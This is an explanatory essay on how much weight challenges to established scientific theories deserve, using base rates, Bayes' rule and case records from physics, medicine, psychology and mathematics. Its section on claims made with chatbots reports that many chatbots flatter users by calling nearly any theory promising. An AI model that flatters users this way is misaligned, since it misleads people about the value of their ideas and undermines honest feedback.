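Magnus and Callender apply the charge to both arguments and add that nobody can supply the missing base rate. It isn't even clear how to count theories, since one like Newtonian mechanics changed over time and varied from one physicist to another. Counting only the theories that scientists now accept would not help, because scientists accepted them largely for being successful. If realists can find out what share of current theories is true, they don't need the no-miracles argument, and if they can't, they have to assume a share that their opponents will reject.

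*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), a conference abstract, replies that a person neglects a base rate only if they have access to it. Realists may therefore not be committing the fallacy, but their conclusion still depends on the unknown base rate.

Stathis Psillos, a leading realist, argued that a low base rate doesn't matter here because only truth explains a theory's success. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, answers with the medical test. Having the disease explains a positive result and being healthy does not, but if the disease is rare enough, most people who test positive are healthy.

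Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about all of science with "retail" ones about particular things, for which base rates are often available. When physicists looked for the W particle, which carries one of the forces in the atomic nucleus, they had to know how often other events would leave similar traces. They could estimate this from independently tested theories of other particles. Nobody could estimate a comparable base rate for "successful theories" in general.

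### Dawid and Hartmann's answer

In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann argued that realists can avoid the problem by starting from the share of theories in a field that succeed. Calculating that share requires counting the theories that failed their tests. A successful theory alone doesn't show how many others failed, just as a winning lottery ticket doesn't show how many tickets lost.

The total probability that a new theory succeeds is:

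P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | ¬T) × P(¬T)

Suppose that a false theory succeeds with probability at most k. Since no probability is greater than 1, the first term is at most P(T) and the second is at most k. So P(S) is at most P(T) + k, and therefore:

P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

If 40% of new theories in a field succeed and k is 0.05, the prior probability that a new theory is true is at least 0.35. This minimum follows from the success rate rather than from an assumption about the prior, because false theories alone could not produce that many successes.

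The bound is slightly tighter if we account for the fact that only false theories can contribute to the second term. P(T) is then at least (P(S) − k)/(1 − k), or about 0.37. At that minimum, about 37 of 100 new theories would be true and 63 false. If all the true ones succeed and 5% of the false ones do, there are 37 true successes and about three false ones, so a successful theory has at least a 0.92 probability of being true.

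The result depends heavily on k. The table gives the lowest possible values when 40% of new theories succeed:

| k | Prior probability of truth | Probability of truth after success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, Nyström (2025) replies to two objections from Florian Boge. Boge first asked why the success of old theories should tell us anything about a new one. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we would not expect a new forecaster to do well merely because she also talked about the weather. Similarly, the success of Newton's theory did not guarantee that general relativity would succeed, and several rival theories of gravity failed.

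Nyström answers that a past success is evidence about the field's success rate. Suppose we think it equally likely that 20% or 60% of the field's theories succeed. We should then give the next theory a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the probability that the rate is 60% rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the theory after that has a 50% chance. If theories start to fail, the estimate falls again. Someone who knows that a new theory differs from the old ones in a relevant way should use that knowledge, but they have to say what the difference is. This seems right, although the estimate will be rough in a field that has tested only a few theories.

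Boge's other objection concerns successful theories that contradict each other. The main examples in *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (Boge 2018) are models of the atomic nucleus. Some treat its protons and neutrons as interacting strongly, like molecules in a drop of liquid, and others treat them as moving almost independently. Both kinds make successful predictions. Suppose that a field's theories fall into five equally large groups, and that theories in different groups can't be true together. Then at most 20% of the theories are true. But Dawid and Hartmann's formula implies that at least 35% are true if the success rate is 40% and k is 0.05.

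Nyström accepts the arithmetic but says it shows only that k must be larger than 0.05. If several incompatible theories succeed, then false theories succeed fairly often. This saves the formula, but realists can now derive a base rate from the success rate only by assuming that false theories rarely succeed, and Laudan's examples were meant to show that they succeed often.

Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, gives another reason to think k might be high. Scientists choose theories by building on earlier results, looking for simplicity and discarding whatever fits the data badly. An empiricist can hold that this method produces successful theories whether or not they are true. In that case false theories succeed as often as true ones, k equals the success rate, and a theory's success doesn't make it more likely to be true, as in the last row of the table. But this doesn't explain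 why the method works, so realists can still argue that it works because it often finds theories that are close to the truth.

Historians might try to estimate k by counting, but Dyck points out that the two sides would count differently. Laudan counts the nineteenth-century wave theory of light as a successful false theory because it posited an ether, while Cornelis Menke has used the theory's repeated successes to support the no-miracles argument. Records of failed theories are also incomplete, and the gaps are not random.

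### Vickers on claims that will last

Peter Vickers avoids most of these counting problems in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) by considering individual claims. He calls a claim future-proof if scientists will never overturn it. He thinks most people should identify such claims by looking at scientific consensus rather than by judging the evidence themselves. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned.

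Continental drift is a natural test. For decades most American geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and in the 1960s they turned out to be wrong. Vickers replies that the rejection was never close to unanimous worldwide, since Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain both supported drift. This is a fair answer, but it also shows how hard it is to establish what past scientists believed. To measure current opinion, Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries in 2023 whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 replied. Surveys like this could let people check whether a claim meets the 95% threshold, provided that scientists who don't reply hold similar views to those who do.

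A perfect record is weaker evidence if it is short. Suppose that 100 independent claims had met the standard and none had failed. Even if the true failure rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of no failures, so the record would rule out only rates much higher than 3%. It would also cover only the time since scientific communities became large, international and diverse, which for many fields is less than a century. Wray's question about what makes the present special applies here too.

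Scientists can also agree for reasons other than the evidence. The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that a consensus is a sign of knowledge only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. Vickers asks for diversity partly for this reason, since people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to make the same mistake. But scientists in many countries now read the same journals and train in similar ways. If Stanford is right that modern institutions discourage radical alternatives, 95% of even a diverse community could agree on a theory because none of them has thought of the right alternative.

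Whether a claim lasts also depends a lot on how it is worded. "The Sun is a star" is very likely to last, partly because it would stay true even if astronomers changed much of what they believe about stars. Nearly all physicists would presumably call it a fact that electrons exist, but physicists in a thousand years could agree and still have a completely different account of what an electron is.

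## How often challenges to established theories succeed

Laudan's list and the replies to it concern how many successful theories turned out to be false. Judging a particular objection requires a different figure, the share of objections that turned out to be right. If a theory survives 200 bad objections and is then refuted by a good one, the theory was false, but only one of the 201 objections was right.

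### Why there is no single rate

As the medical test showed, a base rate depends on the reference class, and one case can belong to several classes. Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, borrows an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A 40-year-old German man with life insurance has a 99.6% chance of reaching 41, but the figure might be 99.8% if he doesn't smoke or drink and 99.0% if he rides a Harley-Davidson. The same man could belong to all three groups.

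An objection belongs to several groups, and the success rate may differ for each. If a retired engineer posts a paper online arguing that an old experiment refutes relativity, the paper is an objection to relativity, an objection from outside the field, and an objection based on published data. A narrower group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and the narrowest contains only this paper, whose success or failure is not yet known. The best choice is usually the narrowest group in which someone has counted a reasonable number of cases.

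It is also unclear how to count challenges to established theories. In December 2015 two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, ATLAS and CMS, reported an unexpected number of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, some 800 times the mass of a proton. Barlow gives the excess over the accepted theory's prediction as 3.9 standard deviations (sigma) in ATLAS and 3.4 in CMS. These figures overstate how unusual the excess was, because both teams had searched a wide range of masses and so were more likely to find a large fluctuation somewhere. The excess disappeared when the experiments took more data. By then theorists had written about 500 papers on what the new particle might be, so we could count the episode as one failed challenge or as about 500.

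Success is just as hard to define. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, and geologists now agree that they move. But he was wrong about the forces that move them, and he accepted measurements that put Greenland's drift away from Europe at ten metres a year or more, when the true speed is a few centimetres a year. Most people would still call his challenge a success. If any challenge counts as a success when scientists later change the theory, even for unrelated reasons, the success rate will be high, at least for young theories. It will be much lower if a challenge counts only when scientists make the change the challenger proposed.

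Finally, most failed objections leave no record. A physicist who notices a mistake in her own objection tells nobody, and journals don't publish lists of the papers they reject. These missing failures make the success rate look too high. A smaller number of successes also go uncounted, because scientists who correct a constant or a calibration rarely describe this as challenging a theory.

### Twelve anomalies in particle physics

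One way to avoid these gaps is to list challenges before their outcomes are known, and then wait. In *Anomalies in Particle Physics*, Crivellin and Mellado (2023) made such a list, though for a different purpose. They reviewed measurements that disagree with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. To qualify, an anomaly had to reach 3 sigma after a correction for the number of places physicists had looked, and to appear in more than one kind of measurement or more than one experiment. It also needed a possible explanation that did not conflict with other data. They included the beta-decay group even though they put part of it just below 3 sigma.

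| Anomaly | Size in the 2023 review | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetism of the muon | 5.1 sigma against one prediction | A newer prediction agrees with the measurement |
| Electron pairs from excited nuclei, suggesting a light new particle | Over 6 sigma | Unconfirmed; a Swiss experiment found no significant signal in 2024 |
| Too many or too few electron neutrinos | 4.8 and about 5 sigma | Unexplained; other experiments count against the simplest explanation, an extra kind of neutrino |
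| Beta decay and the neutron's lifetime | Just under 3 and about 4 sigma | Unconfirmed |
| Decays of mesons into two lighter mesons | Up to 5.6 sigma | Unconfirmed |
| B mesons decaying to tau particles | Just over 3 sigma | Unconfirmed |
| Rare B-meson decays to muon pairs | About 5 sigma in combined fits | Persists, below 5 sigma in the latest analysis |
| Mass of the W boson | 7 sigma in one experiment | The other experiments agree with the Standard Model |
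| Too many electrons and muons in some LHC collisions | Over 5 sigma in one group of measurements | Unconfirmed |
| Possible relatives of the Higgs boson | 3.8 and 3.9 sigma | Unconfirmed |
| Pairs of particle jets, suggesting a heavy new particle | 3.2 sigma | Unconfirmed |
| Too many high-energy electron pairs | About 3 sigma | Unconfirmed |

None of the twelve has become an accepted discovery, and the two that looked most dramatic have mostly gone the Standard Model's way.

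The muon acts like a tiny magnet, and the Standard Model predicts its strength very precisely. The hardest part of the calculation is the effect of hadrons, particles made of quarks, which appear and vanish around the muon. Theorists can estimate this effect from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles, or calculate it by simulating space and time as a grid of points, a method called lattice computation. The prediction behind the 5.1 sigma discrepancy used the collision data. When an international group of theorists switched to lattice results in 2025, their prediction rose by about five times the uncertainty they had given in 2020.

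The muon's magnetism departs by a small amount from the simplest theory. In units of 10⁻¹¹, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) give the measured value of this departure as 116,592,071.5 and the new prediction as 116,592,033. The difference is 38, with an uncertainty of 63, so the gap is now about 0.6 sigma. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the uncertainty comes from the prediction. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (2025), the same two physicists say that theorists must make the prediction four times as precise to take full advantage of the measurement.

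The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) states that the measurement is fully compatible with the 2025 prediction, but that physicists still have to explain why the two methods of prediction disagree. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026), the older calculations looked sound and used real data, so physicists now suspect the collision experiments. One recent collision experiment, CMD-3, conflicts with the earlier ones. The challenge to the Standard Model therefore seems to have failed so far, but physicists do not yet understand everything that produced it.

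The W boson carries the weak nuclear force, and the Standard Model implies that its mass is 80,357 ± 6 MeV. In 2022 the CDF collaboration in the United States published a value of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. CMS later found 80,360.2 MeV with nearly the same precision. *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026) reports that the compatibility probability of all the measurements together is 0.06%, rising to 96.9% without CDF's. The current world average therefore excludes CDF and is 80,362.5 MeV, well within one sigma of the prediction.

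CDF disagrees with the other experiments as well as with the Standard Model, so leaving it out is less suspicious than dropping a result only because it contradicts a theory. The physicists who combined the results compared the measurements with one another, not with the Standard Model. Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, put CDF almost 4 sigma from the rest and also leave it out. Their fit to many other measurements agrees well with the Standard Model. CDF's result is very probably wrong, although nobody has shown where the mistake is.

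Rare B-meson decays are the best surviving candidate for a successful challenge. Space Daily's *At CERN’s Large Hadron Collider, physicists examined a dataset* (2026) describes a new analysis of data representing roughly 650 billion decays, in which a process that happens about once in a million still departs from the prediction. The discrepancy has persisted for about ten years despite a great deal of new data, so it is becoming hard to attribute to chance. However, as with the muon, the prediction depends on hadron effects that are difficult to calculate.

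Crivellin and Mellado did not expect every anomaly to hold up, but thought it statistically unlikely that all of them would disappear. Sigma is a poor basis for that judgement. A fluctuation of 5 sigma has a probability of about one in 3.5 million, but they acknowledge that this figure doesn't account for a wrong prediction or a badly calibrated detector. The discrepancy in the muon's magnetic moment shrank from 5.1 sigma to 0.6 mainly because the prediction changed.

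The list also misses some failures, because it leaves out anomalies that had already vanished by 2023, such as the 750 GeV excess and an apparent difference between how B mesons decay to electrons and to muons. Most of the twelve cases are still open. Even if one anomaly in five were real, there would be a 64% chance that the first two to be settled would both fail, so the list isn't yet enough to show whether the success rate is low or moderate.

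Physicists expect some challenge to the Standard Model to succeed eventually, because it has no particle that could make up dark matter and in its basic form gives neutrinos no mass. Someone can be nearly certain that the theory is incomplete and still think that any given new anomaly will probably not require changing it.

Older cases in physics and astronomy fit the same pattern, although they are mostly individual examples. The astronomer Brown (2014), in *How myths and tabloids feed on anomalies in science*, thinks the vast majority of peculiar findings come from errors in the data or method, or from misunderstanding what existing theories imply. His main example is the Pioneer anomaly, in which two NASA spacecraft leaving the solar system slowed down slightly more than expected. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers about it, many proposing changes to gravity or relativity. The cause turned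 out to be the spacecraft's own heat, which they gave off as infrared light that pushed on them. Brown's own field had a similar anomaly when large galaxies seemed to grow more slowly than simulations of dark matter predicted. Better observations and simulations gradually closed the gap, and no single study settled the matter.

### Reversals in medicine

The figure is much higher in medicine. In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues published a review of every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 tested a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that doctors already used. The results went against the existing practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in the other 79. The practices that failed included hormone therapy to prevent heart disease after the menopause and very tight control of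 blood sugar in intensive care.

In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez, Prasad and colleagues extended the search to more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals, and found 396 reversals. That is about 13%, which roughly agrees with the first study's 146 out of 1,344, or 11%. Both percentages are well below the first study's 40% because they count tests of new treatments, which can't reverse an existing practice, and the 40% figure leaves those tests out.

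In both studies, the 40% is the failure rate of practices that someone thought worth testing and whose trials a leading journal chose to publish, so it doesn't show that 40% of what doctors do is wrong. Researchers seldom spend millions on testing a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting broken legs, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The figure is still useful to a patient whose treatment is about to undergo its first large trial.

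Many of these practices had also never passed a severe test. Doctors adopted them because they made biological sense, or because patients who received them seemed to do better. For example, cardiologists used to put stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, into many patients with stable heart disease. In 2007 a large trial found that adding a stent to drug treatment prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than drugs alone. The trial overturned a belief about what stents achieve, but not the theory that the heart muscle gets its oxygen from blood in the coronary arteries.

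### Dissenting papers in climate science

The theory that human emissions are warming the planet has faced unusually public opposition. In 2016 the Norwegian climate scientist Rasmus Benestad and colleagues re-analysed 38 papers that rejected or played down the human contribution. They wrote software to repeat the calculations and published it so that others could check their work. Katharine Hayhoe, one of the team, wrote that each of the 38 analyses contained an error, and that correcting it brought the result into line with the mainstream view.

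Several papers left out data that did not fit. One team explained temperature changes by natural cycles fitted to about 4,000 years of a Greenland ice-core record. When Benestad's group extended those cycles into the much longer earlier part of the record, they did not match the data. Other papers used unsuitable statistics or ignored basic physics. The dissenting papers also did not agree on an alternative, since some blamed the Sun, others the orbits of the planets and others ocean cycles.

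No successes in 38 attempts would make a success rate above about 8% unlikely if the papers had been drawn at random, but Benestad's group chose papers that had attracted attention. The group's members were also defenders of the theory under attack, and they did not put 38 mainstream papers through the same process. Some of those would surely have had errors too. The more important result is that the dissenting conclusions depended on the errors. A critic could still use the published software to try to show that this is false for a particular paper.

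### Replications in social science

Psychologists have made the largest effort to repeat published findings. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. The larger SCORE project, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, reported in 2026 on claims from 164 papers across the social and behavioural sciences. The findings of about half of the papers were replicated, and the effects were typically less than half as large as in the original studies.

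These figures may mean that someone who challenges a single recent finding in psychology has an even chance of being right, but a single finding isn't an established theory. It often comes from one team that used one method on one group of people, and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. By contrast, when Rolf Zwaan and colleagues repeated nine well-known effects from research on perception, memory and language in 2018, all nine held up. They chose effects already known for being reliable, so this isn't a fair sample of psychology, but it suggests that the failures are concentrated in less tested findings.

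A long list of publications can also make a theory seem better tested than it is. According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. A 2010 review combined 198 tests and found a solid effect. Six years later, 23 laboratories followed a shared plan with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Defenders replied that the task in the new study may not have tired people enough. Even so, the 198 tests were much weaker evidence than their number suggested, because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. A critic who said this in 2010 would have been challenging a widely accepted theory and been largely right.

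### Claimed proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians can in principle settle whether a proof is correct, so their record is less open to dispute. The best-known list of failures concerns whether P equals NP, which means, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a web page of claimed answers, with 116 entries from 1986 to 2016. In 61 the author claimed to prove that P equals NP, in 49 that it doesn't, and in six something else, such as that no proof is possible. Other mathematicians have accepted none of them, and the problem is still open.

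In Woeginger's list, 61 entries claim that P equals NP and 49 claim that it doesn't, so at least 49 of the conclusions are false. If P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, then 49 entries have a true conclusion but a faulty argument. The list therefore measures how often claimed proofs fail rather than how often unpopular conclusions are false. Woeginger also listed only claims that came to his attention, and this problem attracts unusually many amateurs because it is famous and carries a million-dollar prize. Professional mathematicians' claimed proofs of ordinary theorems succeed far more often.

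Across these fields, challenges succeed most often where the accepted view has been tested least. Brown similarly says of the history of science that unexpected results have more limited consequences once a field has a lot of supporting data. But the figures can't establish a trend, because each comes from a different kind of sample, and the challenges are as different as a stent trial and a proof about computers.

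### The challenges that won

People often cite two successful challenges to established theories, Wegener's theory of drifting continents and the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of patients with ulcers and gastritis. At the time doctors mostly blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. In 1983 a society of Australian gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

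In 1994, about twelve years after the discovery, an expert panel at the American National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium, which was sooner than the decades of rejection people often describe. Much of that time went into trials showing that killing the bacteria stopped ulcers from coming back, which Marshall's experiment on himself could not show. Brown adds that doctors had believed for decades that stress caused ulcers without systematically testing the idea. Geologists who rejected drift had not measured whether continents moved, either, and most changed their minds within a few years when evidence from the sea floor arrived in the 1960s. Both challengers overturned a widely held belief, but neither belief had passed the kind of testing that general relativity or the germ theory has.

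Researchers have collected many more such cases. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published a survey of cases in which scientists had resisted discoveries, and traced the resistance to their existing theories and religious beliefs, the low standing of some discoverers, and rivalry between schools of thought. For example, Lord Kelvin at first thought the announcement of X-rays was a hoax, and the botanist Carl Nägeli dismissed Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. In 2009 the physicist Juan Miguel Campanario reported on 19 future Nobel laureates whose discoveries met resistance from other scientists, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees over the work that later won them the prize.

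These studies show that scientists sometimes reject good ideas, and not always for scientific reasons. They can't show how often a rejected idea is good, because Barber and Campanario started from discoveries that turned out to be right. Mizrahi's dictionaries had the same bias towards survivors. If only one challenge in 100 were correct, and historians remembered every correct one but only one in 100 of the others, their readers would conclude that about half of challenges succeed.

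Some dissenters go further and treat rejection as a sign that they are right. An earlier study by Campanario, from 1996, helps to test this because he did not select papers for having run into difficulty. He read 205 commentaries by scientists on their own papers, which were among the most cited ever published, and found that 22 (11%) mentioned any difficulty in doing or publishing the work. The true share could be well above 11%, since some scientists may have had problems and not mentioned them. Still, resistance does not seem to have been the normal experience even of very influential scientists.

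Rejection would count in a dissenter's favour only if correct challengers were rejected more often than mistaken ones. The opposite is much more likely, since one of referees' main jobs is to find errors. If half of correct challengers and 90% of mistaken ones were rejected, a rejection would cut the odds that a challenger was right by almost half. That would still be weak evidence, and a good experiment could easily outweigh it.

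### Claims made with chatbots

Chatbots based on large language models (LLMs) have made it much easier to produce a scientific objection that looks professional. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, warned people who believed they had made a discovery with an LLM's help. According to the post, the number of such people had grown in recent months, and "many more people have been fooled than have come up with actual breakthroughs". New scientific ideas usually turn out to be wrong, so they need careful checking before anyone trusts them.

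This argument relies on a base rate, but the post gives no count to support it. It is still plausible, partly because many chatbots tend to flatter their users. If a chatbot calls nearly every theory promising, good or bad, its praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Yet it may feel to the user like an expert's approval. Before chatbots, someone with a mistaken theory usually met indifference and had to do the writing and algebra alone.

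The class of claims made with AI has changed since the post appeared. By July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomials, formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. An example with two numbers is:

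(x, y) → (x + y², y)

One can calculate how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. The measure of this is called the Jacobian determinant, and here it is:

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The determinant is the same everywhere and is not zero. The function also has an inverse of the same kind, (x, y) → (x − y², y), which recovers the original numbers. According to the conjecture, such an inverse exists whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample showed that this is false for lists of three or more numbers.

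The Jacobian conjecture was not an established theory, because nobody had proved it. But it was notorious for attracting faulty proofs, some of them by good mathematicians, so a sensible reader would have started with low expectations of anyone who claimed to have settled it. Those expectations stopped mattering almost at once, because the claim was a counterexample that readers could check for themselves. They could calculate the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then confirm that two different inputs give the same output. No inverse can exist in that case, because it would have to turn one output back into two different inputs. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

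Suppose only one claimed solution in 1,000 is correct, and a false counterexample would survive this check one time in a million. Passing the check would then move the odds in favour of the claim from 1:999 to about 1,000:1. Getting the same result on different software would raise them further. It doesn't matter whether the counterexample came from a professor, an amateur or a chatbot, because the check doesn't depend on trusting the source.

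Few objections to established theories are this easy to check. A claim that P equals NP would be almost as easy if its author supplied a practical method, since others could try it on problems that no existing program can solve. But a long proof may take experts months to read, and a new theory of gravity may agree with Einstein's in every experiment that anyone can afford. The base rate matters most when a claim is hard to check, because people have to decide how seriously to take it before they can find out whether it is true.

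## How much an objection should change one's confidence

A base rate gives only the starting odds that an objection is right, and the evidence then has to change those odds. For most objections in science, the evidence is an anomaly, an observation that disagrees with an accepted theory's predictions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why one genuine anomaly doesn't refute a theory, though many people assume it does.

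### Duhem's problem

To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs a law of gravity. She also needs auxiliary assumptions, for instance that her telescope is accurate and that no unknown body is pulling on the planet. If the prediction fails, she can reason as follows:

1. If the law and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the planet will be in a certain place.
2. The planet is not there.
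3. So the law or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false.

Logic goes no further than this. Duhem thought physicists had to use "good sense" to decide what to blame.

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, searched near the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune the same night.

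Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets explains about 532 of these, which leaves 43 unexplained. Le Verrier drew attention to the discrepancy in 1859 and again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun. A country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

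In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounts for the missing arcseconds. It adds this much turning to each orbit:

extra turning = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century. Astronomers already had values for all these quantities, so Einstein could not adjust them to fit.

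Le Verrier used the same sensible reasoning both times. The difference between the cases emerged only when astronomers looked for the planet he had proposed in each.

### Dorling's calculation

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and in an auxiliary assumption. His example was the Moon. Ancient eclipse records show that it is speeding up very slightly. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought he had derived all of this acceleration from Newton's theory, but in 1853 Adams found that Laplace had left out some terms and that the theory explained only about half of it.

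Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9, and he gave 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tides have no noticeable effect on the result. He treated the two as independent. The anomaly can't occur if both are true. If tides do matter, he gave an anomaly of this kind a probability of 0.05, whether or not Newton was right. If Newton was wrong and tides don't matter, he gave it only 0.001, because no rival theory predicted an effect of that size.

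| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior probability | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. Newton's theory is true only in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.018/0.02006, or about 0.897, which is barely lower than before. The probability of the auxiliary assumption about tides falls from 0.6 to 0.00006/0.02006, or about 0.003. Astronomers later concluded that tides caused the anomaly by slowing the Earth's rotation, which lengthens the day and makes the Moon seem to speed up.

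The theory escapes because the anomaly is almost as probable if it is true (0.02) as if it is false (0.0206). Different starting numbers give different results:

| Prior for theory | Prior for auxiliary | Probability of the anomaly if only the auxiliary is true | Theory afterwards | Auxiliary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.493 | 0.015 |
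| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.666 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.600 |

Someone who starts out with much less confidence in the theory still barely changes their mind. Confidence in the auxiliary assumption matters far more. If that confidence is 0.999, the same anomaly cuts confidence in the theory from 0.9 to 0.3. The last row shows the effect of a rival theory that makes the anomaly likely. Both changes happened with Mercury. Failed searches made astronomers surer that Vulcan did not exist, and then Einstein's theory predicted the anomaly without Vulcan.

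### Choosing priors to protect a theory

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objected in the 1990s that a calculation like Dorling's can justify blaming whatever a scientist wants to blame. If a defender of the theory gives the auxiliary assumption a prior probability of 0.6 and a critic gives it 0.999, the same data lead each to the conclusion they hoped for.

The physicist Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, thinks many of his colleagues start with a gut feeling about how likely a claim is and, when new evidence arrives, adjust their priors until the answer matches that feeling, without noticing it. He proposes stating priors before the evidence comes in. He reconstructed his own for an unexplained glow of gamma rays from the centre of our galaxy. As he recalled, around 2008 he gave a probability of 5.6% that dark matter would produce such a glow, 10% that a large population of pulsars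 (spinning remnants of stars) would, and about 85% that there would be no glow. After telescopes found the glow, only the first two possibilities were left, so the probability of dark matter rose to 5.6/15.6, or about 36%. He admits that another expert could reasonably have started with different priors, and his figures depend on his memory of what he thought 15 years earlier.

Hooper also points out that people with different priors come to agree as data accumulate. This is true if nobody starts with a prior of zero and everyone agrees on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, but people who dispute an anomaly often disagree about those probabilities.

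Explaining away an anomaly still leaves a theory somewhat less probable. In Dorling's example, each anomaly lowers the odds on the theory by about 3%, so about 74 such anomalies, each needing a new excuse, would reduce its probability from 0.9 to 0.5. An excuse is also usually a claim that others can test, as Le Verrier's were. The best way to guard against convenient priors is to find out how often similar assumptions have failed before, and there is some evidence on this for measuring instruments.

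### Five sigma and looking elsewhere

If a theory and the stated error estimates are both correct, chance alone will produce an excess of at least 3 sigma (standard deviations) about once in 740 tries, 4 sigma once in 32,000, and 5 sigma once in 3.5 million. Particle physicists usually require 5 sigma before announcing a discovery.

The 5 sigma rule dates from the 1960s, when particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace it to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce more than a hundred 3 sigma bumps and several 4 sigma bumps every year, but a 5 sigma bump only about once every 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma. Another physicist, Luis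 Alvarez, described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first person to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

The more places a search covers, the more likely it is to find a random fluctuation in one of them. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. If a fluctuation has a small probability p in any one place, the chance of finding one somewhere among N independent places is about N × p. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson in 2012, the excess in its data had a significance of 5.9 sigma at the mass where it appeared. ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses, and accounting for this multiplied the probability of a fluctuation by about 100 and reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma.

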